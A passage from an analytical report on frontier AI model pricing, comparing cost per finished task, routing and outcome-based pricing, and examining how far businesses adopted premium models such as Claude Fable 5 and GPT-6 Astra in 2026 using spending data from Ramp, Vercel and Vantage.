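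The commodity view has two weak points. One is that a small difference in ability can matter a lot in long tasks. If an agent has to get 20 steps right in a row, a model that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes 82% of tasks, while a model that succeeds at 97% finishes 54%. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, which narrows the gap, but readers can learn little about long tasks from a figure such as "90% of the capability" unless they know how the tester measured it.

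The other weak point is that customers who can easily switch to a cheaper model can also switch to a better one. Michael Levine, chief financial officer of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that he could not make a three- or five-year bet on AI because "someone can jump over everybody else". He was worried about being stuck with an inferior product. Buyers like him avoid long commitments, which reduces demand for the most capable models only if the better model isn't worth the difference in price.

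### A ladder of prices

On the ladder view, a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper, but sellers keep releasing more capable models at a premium. Customers pay the premium for work no other model can do, and when a cheaper model catches up, the premium moves to the next release. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026), which analyzes whether AI revenue can pay for the data centers, also emphasizes how fast a given level of ability gets cheaper. But its conclusion is closer to the commodity view, because it finds that cheaper tokens won't pay for the investment on their own. The ladder view has no proponent as prominent as Anthropic or Slok, and it is best treated as a model of the market.

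Economists have long studied how one company should sell several versions of a product to buyers who value quality differently. An airline does this with business and economy seats. It can't tell how much each passenger would pay, so it offers a menu and lets passengers sort themselves. The difficulty is that a passenger who would pay for business class may settle for a cheap economy seat if the difference in price is too large. For AI models, this limits the premium a seller can charge:

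price of the best model − price of the cheaper model ≤ value of the best model − value of the cheaper model

Both values on the right are what the results are worth to a particular customer, so the limit varies by customer.

Suppose a research team values the best model's results at $100 per task and a cheaper model's at $30, while a customer-service department values them at $25 and $20. The best model costs the seller $10 per task to run and the cheaper one $2. If the seller offers only the best model, it should charge $100 and sell only to the researchers, for a profit of $90. If it also offers the cheaper model at $20, it earns $18 from customer service. But the researchers would then gain $10 per task by buying the cheaper model, so the seller has to lower the best model's price to $90 to keep them from switching. Its profit from the researchers falls to $80, but its total profit rises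 to $98.

Competition and technical progress then change what the seller can charge the researchers:

| Situation | Value of best model | Value of cheaper model | Price of cheaper model | Highest price for best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company sells both models | $100 | $30 | $20 | $90 |
| A rival sells the cheaper model at cost | $100 | $30 | $2 | $72 |
| The cheaper model improves | $100 | $80 | $2 | $22 |
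| The company releases a better top model | $170 | $80 | $2 | $92 |

In this example, price competition costs the seller $18 per task, and the improvement in the cheaper model costs it another $50. A rival's price cut therefore hurts the top tier less than a cheaper model that can do the researchers' work. The new release restores the old price only because it is worth $70 more to the researchers than the model it replaces. If it were worth only $5 more, the seller could charge $27.

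The same inequality can describe the other views. Anthropic is in effect betting that each new model will be worth much more to many customers than the cheap alternatives. Clements thinks most customers resemble the customer-service department, which would pay at most $5 extra for the best model, less than the additional cost of running it.

Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin developed a fuller theory for language models in *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025). In their model, customers differ in their tasks and in how much errors cost them. Customers get more accurate results by using more tokens or by paying for fine-tuning, which is further training of the model for their own purposes. The economists found that although the seller can't observe the differences between customers directly, it can do as well as possible by offering a menu of two-part tariffs, each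 combining a fixed fee with a charge for use. Customers who use the models more intensively pay a higher markup over cost.

The theory helps explain why AI companies offer a range of models and plans, but it assumes a single seller. A monopolist could hold back its cheaper model to protect sales of its best one. Anthropic instead undercut Fable 5 with Opus 5 within months, perhaps because a rival would otherwise have done so. Competition may also explain why labs give their largest customers discounts, which seems at odds with the higher markups the theory predicts.

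How well a lab does on the ladder depends largely on how long each lead lasts. Businesses need time to test a new model and adapt their software to it, so a lead of four months may leave only two months of heavy use at the full premium. Some customers will skip the top model if they expect a cheaper equivalent soon, although waiting means leaving the work undone or giving it to people. Thompson argues that a slowdown in AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has called for on safety grounds, would also help the labs commercially, since several of their problems come from how fast models improve. But a slowdown would extend a lab's lead only if the makers of cheaper models slowed down too.

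### What each view predicts

The views lead to different expectations on five points:

| | Growth view | Commodity view | Ladder view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost per task** | The top tier is cheaper per finished task on hard work, and more work becomes possible | A cheaper model wins on most tasks, even after failures and checking | The top tier wins on hard tasks at launch and loses its advantage within months |
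| **Uptake** | The top tier's share of spending rises as models improve | The share stays small | The share rises after each launch and falls when a cheaper model catches up |
| **Response to price** | Customers pay more for better models, and price cuts bring in enough new use to raise total spending | Customers leave when a rival is cheaper, and price cuts reduce total spending | Customers pay a premium only while nothing cheaper does the same work |
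| **Breadth of customers** | Heavy spending spreads from technology companies to the rest of the economy | Heavy spending stays with a small group | A few customers with hard problems buy first, and the rest follow when the price falls |
| **Cost of supply** | Profits on current models pay for the next ones | Prices fall toward the cost of running the models, with little left for training | Each model has to earn back its development cost before its lead ends |

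A low share for the top tier one month after launch could mean that customers don't want the model or that they are still testing it. If the share stayed low for several months while no cheaper model could do the same work, that would be stronger evidence against the growth view. Separating the ladder view from the other two requires data that follow individual models from launch to replacement.

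Economists measure the response to price by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity customers buy for each 1% change in price. If a seller cuts prices by 20%, customers have to buy 25% more tokens to keep revenue level. According to 许, Slok describes demand for computing power as highly sensitive to price. Taken alone, that would mean a lab could cut its prices and earn more revenue, because customers would buy so much more. But Slok's comment about compute that is "effectively free" suggests that customers will use more tokens without spending more money.

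Both statements can be true if one describes demand for a single model and the other describes demand for AI overall. A customer who drops Fable for an open-weight model is very sensitive to Fable's price, even if the customer's total use of AI barely changes. Evidence that customers switch between models therefore doesn't show whether cheaper tokens raise total spending.

Where customers get their money matters as well as how many there are. Slok points out in Apollo's *Circularity in AI Shows Up in Token Spending Too* that many of the heaviest spenders are start-ups paying with venture capital instead of earnings. Their spending could grow for years without being evidence that the work pays for itself. The growth view would have better support if established companies raised their spending out of profits.

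How much a lab needs to earn from premium prices depends partly on what its next model costs to develop. Suppose a top model's premium brings in $1 billion a month and its successor costs $5 billion to develop. The premium covers that cost only if the model keeps its lead for at least five months. With a shorter lead, the lab would have to earn more from its cheaper models, spend less on development or rely on investors, even if customers were happy to pay the top price while it lasted.

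## Whether a dearer model costs more per finished task

OpenAI defends pricing GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol by pointing to the cost of a finished task. *OpenAI、Anthropic推出新指标* (张) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in July 2026 that a cheap model may need more attempts, more time or more human review, while a more capable one can finish the same task in one attempt. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, joked that the labs want customers to think of open-source tokens as cheap toilet paper, which does the job but takes more sheets and has other unpleasant side effects. Whether Friar is right depends on how often each model fails and how much it costs to detect those failures.

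### The cost of one success

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the cost of a correct answer as the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. For most real work, the customer also has to check the result. Suppose each attempt costs *c* for the model and *v* for the check and succeeds with probability *p*. If an attempt fails, the customer starts again from the beginning. The expected total cost *E* is then the cost of one attempt plus, with probability 1 − *p*, the whole expected cost again:

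*E* = (*c* + *v*) + (1 − *p*) × *E*

Solving for *E* gives

*E* = (*c* + *v*) / *p*

Take a task that needs 40,000 output tokens, and ignore the input. One attempt costs $0.80 on GPT-5.6 Sol, at $20 per million output tokens, and $2.00 on Astra, at $50. Suppose that Sol succeeds 60% of the time and Astra 80%. The expected cost of one success is then:

| Cost of checking each attempt | Sol | Astra |
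|---|---|---|
| Free | $1.33 | $2.50 |
| $2.80 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| $10 | $18.00 | $15.00 |

When software can check the result for almost nothing, as with code that has good automated tests, Sol is the better buy even though it fails twice as often. Astra soon becomes cheaper if a person has to read the result. At a labor cost of $60 an hour, the break-even point of $2.80 pays for less than three minutes of reading.

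When checking is free, the more expensive model costs less per finished task only if its success rate is higher by a larger factor than its price. Astra's price was 2.5 times Sol's, so unless Astra used fewer tokens, it could not cost less on any task that Sol completed more than 40% of the time. As checking gets more expensive, reliability matters more relative to the model's price. The checking cost at which the two models break even has changed little since September. It is $3.20 at the current prices of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, if the assumed success rates are unchanged.

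### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds only if the customer catches every failure. Suppose instead that the checker misses one wrong result in ten. About 6.3% of the results accepted from Sol would then be wrong, compared with 2.4% from Astra. If each mistake costs $100 to fix, mistakes add an average of $6.25 to the cost of an accepted result from Sol and $2.44 to one from Astra. That $3.81 difference is more than three times the difference in token cost between one attempt with Sol and one with Astra.

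Few buyers seem to measure whether a more expensive model costs more per finished task. The AI Downside's *'Expensive AF'* (2026) collected reactions to Astra from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One user argued that a more expensive model is worth using for code review only if it catches bugs that a cheap one misses, and complained that "nobody runs that test, everyone quotes the benchmark".

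The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often fail for the same reason. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three attempts at each of 56 research projects that physicists had built from their own work. Astra passed 23.2% of its attempts at maximum effort. If every attempt had had that chance independently, Astra would have passed at least once on about 55% of the projects, but it did so on only 30%. The physicists who reviewed Astra's failures found that it often checked its results with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the results. On such a task, another attempt may cost money without making success more likely. *Cost-of-Pass* assigns an infinite cost to a task that a model can never do.

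Failed attempts also delay the result, which matters if someone is waiting for it. At the success rates assumed above, Sol needs 1.67 attempts on average and Astra 1.25. The length of each attempt can also differ. In OpenAI's simulations of office work on a computer, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75.

### Whether Astra's token savings covered its price

OpenAI told business customers that it had trained Astra to use fewer tokens and need fewer retries, resulting in "lower cost per task". Popular AI calculated that, for the same mix of input and output, a single attempt was cheaper with Astra only if it used less than 40% of the tokens Sol used. Higgsfield AI, a customer quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement, reported using up to 20% fewer tokens than with other models it had tested. An attempt that used 20% fewer tokens with Astra would still have cost twice as much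 as with Sol at Sol's promotional price.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, measured what Astra cost in practice. Its Intelligence Index combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and its Coding Agent Index covers software work. For each index, it reports the average cost of one attempted task. On September 9, with all three models at maximum effort, the results were roughly as follows:

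| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index score | 53 | 47 | 53 |
| Cost per task | $3.26 | $2.00 | $7.63 |
| Coding Agent Index score | 62 | 55 | 62 |
| Cost per task | $7.09 | $6.20 | $11.80 |

OpenAI's claim holds against Fable 5.1, which had the same list prices as Astra for input and output but used almost three times as many output tokens on the Intelligence Index. The claim falls short against Sol, because Astra's token savings offset most but not all of its higher price. Astra cost about 60% more per task than Sol on the Intelligence Index and 15% more on the coding index. It also completed more of the coding work, and each success cost roughly $11 with either model. That estimate divides the cost per task by the coding score, which is an average of success rates.

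The comparison also depended on Sol's promotional price. At OpenAI's June prices for Sol, each coding task would have cost at least $7.70, more than on Astra. But the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, released later that September, made Astra's savings less noticeable on a bill.

Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol on the coding tasks, but its bill was 15% higher. With the same mix of tokens as Sol, its bill would have been 17% lower. Much of the reduction in tokens was probably in cached input, which is cheap, so the tokens Astra did use cost more on average.

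Results like these depend on the choice of tests. On launch day, Astra only tied with Sol on the Intelligence Index, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relayed the verdict that its higher price outweighed its token savings. Artificial Analysis revised the index the next day, and the new version put Astra six points ahead. By November, on a later version, Artificial Analysis put Astra's cost at $6.24 per task, nearly double the September figure, although Astra's prices had not changed. Cost per task is useful for comparing models on the same tests, but it doesn't reliably predict what a given user will pay.

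Some users made the opposite mistake and ignored token use. The AI Downside quotes one who noted that Astra at low effort had the same index score as Sol at high effort. The user compared only their prices per million tokens and concluded that Astra cost 2.5 times as much for the same result.

Fewer retries can save more money than fewer tokens, but only on work where the cheaper model often fails. The success rates OpenAI published at launch can be used to calculate how many tokens Astra could use, relative to Sol, before it cost more per success. This calculation again assumes that checking is free, that both models use the same mix of tokens, and that Sol is sold at its promotional price.

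| Test | Astra | Sol | Astra's break-even token use, as a share of Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific research) | 64.6% | 22.4% | 115% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 91% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding and command-line work) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 62% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 47% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.1% | 72.7% | 41% |

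On the scientific tasks, Astra could use more tokens than Sol and still cost less per success. On DeepSWE, where the two models did almost equally well, Astra had to use nearly 60% fewer tokens to match Sol's cost per success. The top model's higher price is therefore easiest to justify on tasks that the next model down mostly fails.

The software around a model can affect the cost as much as the choice of model. Willison cites two results for Astra from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI models work out unfamiliar puzzle games. With ARC Prize's default software, the full test cost $26,000 and Astra scored 62.7%, or about $415 per percentage point. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, the test cost $19,000 and Astra scored 99.9%, or about $190 per point. The adapted software kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, so it could build on its earlier work.

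### Costs on research problems

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, tested five agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The agents could search the web and run code. Each made one attempt per problem, and the researchers compared its final answer with a reference solution. The last column below divides the total cost by the number of problems solved:

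| Model | Solved | Tokens, millions | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 37 | $116 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 211 | $240 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 607 | $95 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 1,026 | $37 | $1.39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 972 | $312 | $14.84 |

Prices per token would have been a poor guide to these bills. Opus 5.5 cost 60% less per token than Astra for both input and output, but its total bill was twice Astra's because it used almost six times as many tokens. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, solved the fewest problems and would have cost the most at API rates. The researchers used it through a subscription instead, which cost $180 for this test and another one combined.

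DeepSeek's model cost the least per solved problem, but it got 23 of the 50 wrong. By the formula above, it stays cheaper than Astra only if checking an answer costs less than about $1.20, which might pay for a minute of a physicist's time. Checking these answers was hard even for specialists. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then corrected the marks after the experts who had set those problems found errors in their own solutions.

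The work that You and colleagues set was much broader. Their agents had to review the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. To pass, an agent needed correct numbers and a paper that met every essential requirement set by the physicist behind the task. No model passed more than 27.4% of its attempts. For three OpenAI models, the average cost per attempt and the pass rate imply these costs per pass:

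| Model | Cost per attempt | Attempts passed | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | $10.35 | 7.1% | $145 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | $26.91 | 23.2% | $116 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5.33 | 19.6% | $27 |

Here Astra cost less per finished task than the model it replaced at the top of OpenAI's range, because it cost 2.6 times as much per attempt but passed more than three times as often. But within three months of Astra's launch, OpenAI had a smaller model that passed almost as often at a fifth of the cost, much as the ladder view predicts. Astra would cost less per finished task than the smaller model only if checking each attempt cost more than about $110. Checking a physics paper could cost that much, but the difference between the two models' pass rates is within the margin of error, so the break-even point could be far from $110.

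Fable 5.1, Anthropic's top-tier model, cost more per finished task than Opus 5.5, the newer model one tier down. It cost more per attempt and passed 11.3% of its attempts, compared with 27.4% for Opus.

On the hardest problems, most of the money can go to failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of five models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of Astra resolved two and used up the $300 on each of the other 66. Those failures cost at least $19,800, or $9,900 per conjecture resolved. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1, resolved none, so no price per token would have made them cheaper for this work.

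### Routing

Routing means sending each task to the cheapest model likely to do it well enough. A company can sort tasks in advance, or it can try a cheap model on everything and pass the failures to a better one. Popular AI's rule of thumb is to use Sol for work it already does reliably and Astra where the work is difficult or failure is expensive.

Trying the cheap model first does not help if all tasks are equally likely to fail. In the earlier example with free checking, one attempt on Sol, followed by Astra if Sol fails, costs $0.80 + 0.4 × $2.50 = $1.80 per success. That is more than using Sol throughout and less than using Astra throughout. Under this assumption, the cost of the mixed approach always falls between the two.

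Routing can save money when failures cluster on hard tasks. Suppose that both models can do 60 tasks out of 100, only Astra can do another 20, and neither can do the rest. The success rates are still 60% and 80%, but repeating a failed attempt is now pointless. Each approach below completes the same 80 tasks, with these costs per completed task:

| Approach | Free checking | $10 per check |
|---|---|---|
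| Astra for everything | $2.50 | $15.00 |
| Sol first, then Astra for the failures | $2.00 | $19.50 |
| Sol for the 60 easy tasks and Astra for the other 40 | $1.60 | $14.10 |

Trying Sol first saves 20% when checking is free but raises the cost by 30% when each check costs $10, because someone has to check 40 tasks twice. Sorting the tasks perfectly by difficulty in advance saves 36% with free checking and 6% with $10 checks. Real sorting would save less, since a company rarely knows beforehand which tasks are hard.

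The physics results give a rough idea of the savings on real problems. Astra solved every problem that any of the other models solved, so a team could have tried DeepSeek's model first and used Astra only for the 23 failures without losing any answers. If those 23 had cost Astra its average of $2.33 each, the total would have been about $91, or 22% less than using Astra for everything. But harder problems probably cost more than average, and at $3.43 each the saving would disappear. Even at the average cost, the saving would disappear if each of the 23 extra checks cost more than $1.10. Trying Gemini 3.8 Flash first would have raised the total to about $132, because Gemini's attempts cost almost as much as Astra's.

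A customer can also save money by lowering a model's effort setting. In November, Artificial Analysis measured Astra's cost on the Intelligence Index at $1.42 per task at low effort, where it scored 43, and $6.24 at maximum effort, where it scored 57. At medium effort, it scored 52 and used a third as many output tokens as at maximum. OpenAI encouraged this approach in July, when it cut the prices of its smaller GPT-5.6 models and advised customers to ask how much intelligence a result needs instead of "which model belongs to which task".

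### Charging by result

A seller can charge directly for finished work. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI lets some major customers choose to pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer-support conversation. Salesforce and other software companies have begun to try similar pricing. Friar has said OpenAI is testing prices based on business results in response to customers who want a return on their spending, according to 中金在线's *和众汇富研究手记：OpenAI试水效果定价* (2026).

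OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, expects companies to stop watching token costs closely as other firms take over managing them. In July he predicted that within 12 months corporate technology departments would focus more on pricing by result (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*). In *性能追平却逆势提价2.5倍*, 杨 thinks OpenAI could eventually set prices by a project's complexity, the time it takes or the value of its output.

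Under such a contract, the seller pays for failed attempts, so it needs a price above its cost per success. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charged $0.99 for each conversation its AI agent resolved, though it expected each one to cost $1.21. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) quotes Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, as saying the company "took a hit on each resolution at the start". McCabe says the product later became as profitable as ordinary software. A fixed price per result lets the seller keep the gain when models get cheaper or fail less often, at least until competitors lower their prices.

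Rike and Buchanan cite a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies building AI products charged this way, up from 18% six months earlier. The method suits customer support because a resolved conversation is fairly easy to recognize and a seller with thousands of conversations can average out the expensive ones. Buyers and sellers would find it much harder to agree on whether a legal memo or a physics paper had succeeded.

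Charging per success doesn't remove the customer's cost of checking either. Suppose a seller charges $5 per success for the task in the first example, and the customer spends $10 checking each attempt. Using Sol instead of Astra saves the seller $1.17 per success. But the customer has to check more failures, so the customer's total cost per success, including the $5 fee, rises from $17.50 to $21.67. Unless the contract sets a minimum success rate or makes the seller pay for checking, the seller has a reason to use the cheaper model even when the better one would cost less overall.

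## How far businesses took up the top tier in 2026

Most of what is known about which AI models American businesses chose in 2026 comes from Ramp, a company that handles business card payments and bills. Its figures became the main evidence that companies were balking at the price of Claude Fable 5, so it matters how Ramp gets them.

### What Ramp can and cannot see

Ramp bases its monthly AI Index on payments by its own customers, about 70,000 US firms in the summer and more than 85,000 by the autumn. Its software reads the receipts and bills that customers upload and identifies AI products by the seller's name and the items listed. A firm counts as an AI user in any month it pays for AI, whether it buys one subscription or a million dollars' worth of tokens. Kharazian reported that 56.8% of the firms used AI in October by this measure; 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI.

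Payments are a better record of company spending than surveys, but they miss free tools and work that employees do on personal accounts. They probably also understate use of Google's AI, because some firms get it as part of Google Workspace, its office software. Kharazian made the point about Google to Business Insider, according to *7月美国AI消费* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The article adds that Ramp's customers are smaller than American businesses in general. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) notes that they also lean toward start-ups and technology firms.

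A card payment to Anthropic doesn't show which model the customer used. To identify the model, Ramp relies on a smaller sample, the customers of its Token Spend Management software, which imports usage and billing records from the AI companies. Ramp warns that this sample doesn't represent all the AI spending it sees, though it finds the results "directionally similar". The sample is weighted even more toward technology firms than the main index, and Kharazian concluded in August that the true uptake of Fable was probably lower than he had measured.

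Ramp also revises its figures as late transactions arrive. In August, it estimated that the top 1% of firms spent a median of $7,400 per employee in July. A month later the July figure was about $8,000, and by November SaaStr was quoting $9,873, a third more than the first estimate. The top 1% is a small and volatile group, so other figures may be steadier, but small monthly changes in any of them deserve caution.

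Ramp has a commercial interest in the subject. Surana, the product manager who announced its token software, also promotes Ramp Router, which sends requests to cheaper models when it predicts they will do well enough. Reports that businesses are overpaying for top models help sell both products. But Ramp also publishes figures that don't suit that sales pitch, such as the rise in frontier models' share of spending in October.

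### Fable 5's first summer

Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, soon withdrew it under a government order, and put it back on sale on July 1. Over the following month, Fable accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. A Fable token therefore cost about twice as much, on average, as a token from Anthropic's other models.

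*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026), published in the Financial Times in late August, reported that Fable's share had leveled off at about 11%. Hammond wrote that this broke a pattern of companies choosing the most powerful model by default, and that earlier top models had caught on faster. Miles Clements of Accel, an investor in Anthropic, told the newspaper that the period when customers chose only frontier models "was not a durable era". He expects the largest models to serve increasingly as showcases.

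A table of Ramp's July figures seems at first to contradict the 11%. Willison (2026), in a blog post on Hammond's article, listed the ten Anthropic models on which businesses spent the most:

| Model | Share of spending, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (on sale from July 24) | 3.5% |
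| Four other Claude models | 4.7% |
| **Total** | **63.0%** |

The list doesn't account for the other 37%. If that money went to other companies' models, the table would show shares of all AI spending, but those shares would then add up to more than 100%. Ramp also found that spending on Fable in July was about 75% of spending on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would put Sol at 10.7% of all AI spending. Sol accounted for 23% of spending on OpenAI, so OpenAI's share would be about 46%. Together with Anthropic's 63%, that comes to 109%.

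More probably, the table covers spending on Anthropic alone, as Willison's description suggests, and most of the missing 37% is spending that Ramp could not match to a model, possibly including subscriptions. In that case, Fable's share of spending on the ten named models is 8.0 / 63.0, or 12.7%, which is close to Ramp's 11.4%. Smaller models outside the top ten or slightly different dates could explain the remaining gap.

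On either reading, Fable came third among Anthropic's models. Businesses spent five times as much on the various versions of Opus, one step down, as on Fable. Ramp's approximate prices suggest that a Fable token cost twice as much as a token from Sol, then OpenAI's best model. If so, businesses bought less than 40% as many Fable tokens as Sol tokens.

Opus 5 overtook Fable almost at once. Its 3.5% share in July came from only eight days on sale, an average of 0.44 percentage points a day, compared with 0.26 for Fable over the whole month. According to Hammond, businesses were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable by late August.

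Even a disappointing share of 11% could be a lot of money. Anthropic told shareholders that its July revenue came to $65 billion at an annual rate, and 11% of that is about $7 billion. This figure only illustrates the possible scale, because Ramp's customers are not typical enough of Anthropic's to support a real estimate.

### Higher shares among developers

Two other companies recorded much higher shares for Fable. Vercel runs AI Gateway, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Fable took 13.2% of all spending there in July, second only to Opus 4.8. The *Model index* from Vantage, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, puts Fable at 28.4% of spending in the first two weeks of August, close behind Opus 5 at 31.6%.

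Ramp's figures imply that its customers spent about 1.5 times as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's. Fable's share of all their AI spending was therefore at most 7%. The three sources compare as follows:

| Source | Period | Fable 5's share of all AI spending | Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | July | At most 7% | 11% |
| Vercel | July | 13% | 20% |
| Vantage | August 1–14 | 28% | About a third |

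None of these is a random sample of businesses. Vercel's customers are developers with applications in use, and Vercel values every request at list price, which ignores private discounts. Among Vantage's customers, at least 86% of spending went to Anthropic's models. Ramp covers the widest range of businesses, so its figure is probably the best guide to a typical firm. But by Ramp's figures, 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and those heavy spenders may resemble Vantage's customers more than Ramp's median firm.

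In the Vantage figures, 3,224 developers used Fable in the first half of August, compared with 10,570 for Opus 5. The average Fable developer spent about three times as much on Fable as the average Opus 5 developer spent on Opus 5. Fable's price was only double, so its developers probably used more tokens each as well. This would make sense if companies kept Fable for their hardest work or their most demanding programmers, and it suggests that some of them thought it was worth the money.

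### Price and the other explanations

Analysts and investors told Hammond that uptake was slow mainly because of Fable's price and because older models were good enough for most work. But several other things happened to Fable that summer, and any of them could have slowed uptake.

The Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, citing national security. Vercel describes a three-week suspension under export controls. A business that had just built Fable into its software would have had to replace it quickly, and might hesitate to rely on it again. When Fable became available again, daily use on Vercel's gateway returned to almost exactly its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Anthropic may therefore have lost some early customers because of the order, but new ones made up the volume. Hammond reported that by late August, analysts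 and investors thought political uncertainty mattered less than price and performance. The order is a much better explanation for the weakness in June than for the lack of growth in August.

Apart from price, data-retention rules seem the most serious explanation for limited adoption. Kharazian told Hammond that such rules, imposed by the administration, had also hampered adoption. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discusses Fable's data-retention problem in its prospectus, and he counts it among the reasons for the company's weak third quarter. Such rules normally require a provider to store what customers send for some period, so a law firm or hospital that has promised not to let suppliers keep its data could not use the model at any price. Both the rules and a high price would produce roughly the pattern in Vantage's figures, with few users but heavy use by each, so the two explanations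 are hard to separate.

Opus 5 went on sale too late in July to explain Fable's slow start. For most of that month, Anthropic's main alternative to Fable was Opus 4.8, which cost half as much and which many businesses already used. Opus 5 could well explain why Fable's share then stopped rising. It also makes the August figure harder to interpret. Opus 5 was a close substitute and appeared only a little over three weeks after Fable returned, so nobody can tell whether more businesses would have adopted Fable if they had had several months to test it first.

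Anthropic may have lacked the chips to serve more Fable customers. Mowshowitz thinks the company will need more computing power than the $800 billion worth it has already committed to buy. But Anthropic made cached input much cheaper with Fable 5.1, which would be odd if it already had more customers than it could serve. There could still have been a shortage in July if the new version was much cheaper to run, but the price cut makes a shortage unlikely as the main cause.

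Price is still the best single explanation, although businesses did pay high prices for some models. In July, customers of Vercel's gateway paid 4.4 times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for everyone else's, even though they could switch models by changing one line of code. They paid much more for Opus than for the cheap models, but most did not pay twice the Opus price for Fable. The 19-step agent task in the first section would have cost $5.80 on Fable 5 and $2.90 on either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, if all three used the same number of tokens. Opus was usually good enough, so a customer had to believe that Fable's result was worth the extra $2.90.

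Kharazian came closer to this view in September. In August he had called Fable a new upper bound on what businesses would spend. Fortune (2026) then quoted him as saying, "It's not that businesses aren't willing to pay high prices." He said they compare a price with those of other products, and that the mid-tier models were also very good. This explanation is easier to defend than a fixed ceiling, because it allows for a higher price if the next model is far enough ahead of the alternatives.

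The venture investor Tunguz concluded from the same Ramp data that demand is price-elastic. Shares from a single month can't establish this, because Fable differed from its rivals in more than price. A better test would compare Fable's sales before and after Anthropic's later price cuts, adjusting for improvements in the model.

### The precedent of GPT-4.5

Like Fable, GPT-4.5 was an expensive model that got a cool reception. When OpenAI released it in February 2025, it cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for input and 15 times as much for output. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many key tasks at much lower cost, and gave developers three months to stop using GPT-4.5 in the API.

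Both models had a cheaper rival from the same company within about two months, but the price gaps were very different. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus, which is easy to justify for a hard enough task. A model that costs 15 or 30 times as much has to do something the cheaper one can't do at all. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic continued its model line, releasing Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and lowering the cost of use each time. Either Fable was selling well enough to continue, or Anthropic expected it to sell well enough at a lower price.

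### The autumn models

By mid-September, businesses could choose between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at the same headline prices. Neither model, nor any version of Opus or Sol, was among the ten most used on OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* in the week to September 15, Astra's second week on sale. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, came first with 17.4 trillion tokens, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came tenth with 2.43 trillion.

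A ranking by tokens is a poor guide to spending, however. Astra cost 50 times as much as Luna for input and about 42 times as much for output. At list prices and with a similar mix of tokens, Astra could have brought in as much money as Luna with about 400 billion tokens, a sixth of what it needed for tenth place. OpenRouter cautions that its ranking doesn't measure spending or the use of models that customers buy directly from the labs. The ranking does show that most of the volume on this marketplace was going to cheap models, as it had been in August. Tunguz calculated that six models accounted for 80% of OpenRouter's volume in the week of August 10, at an average of $0.50 per million tokens. Fable 5 cost $20 per million tokens by the same kind of average.

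Ramp's September letter, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, reports that the more expensive models, Opus, Fable and Sol, accounted for 45% of its customers' tokens. Their share had fallen from a peak of 53% in August but was still above its level at the start of July. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the company-wide default because these performed well and cost less. Employees at such companies might still be able to use Fable for a hard problem, but they would have to select it.

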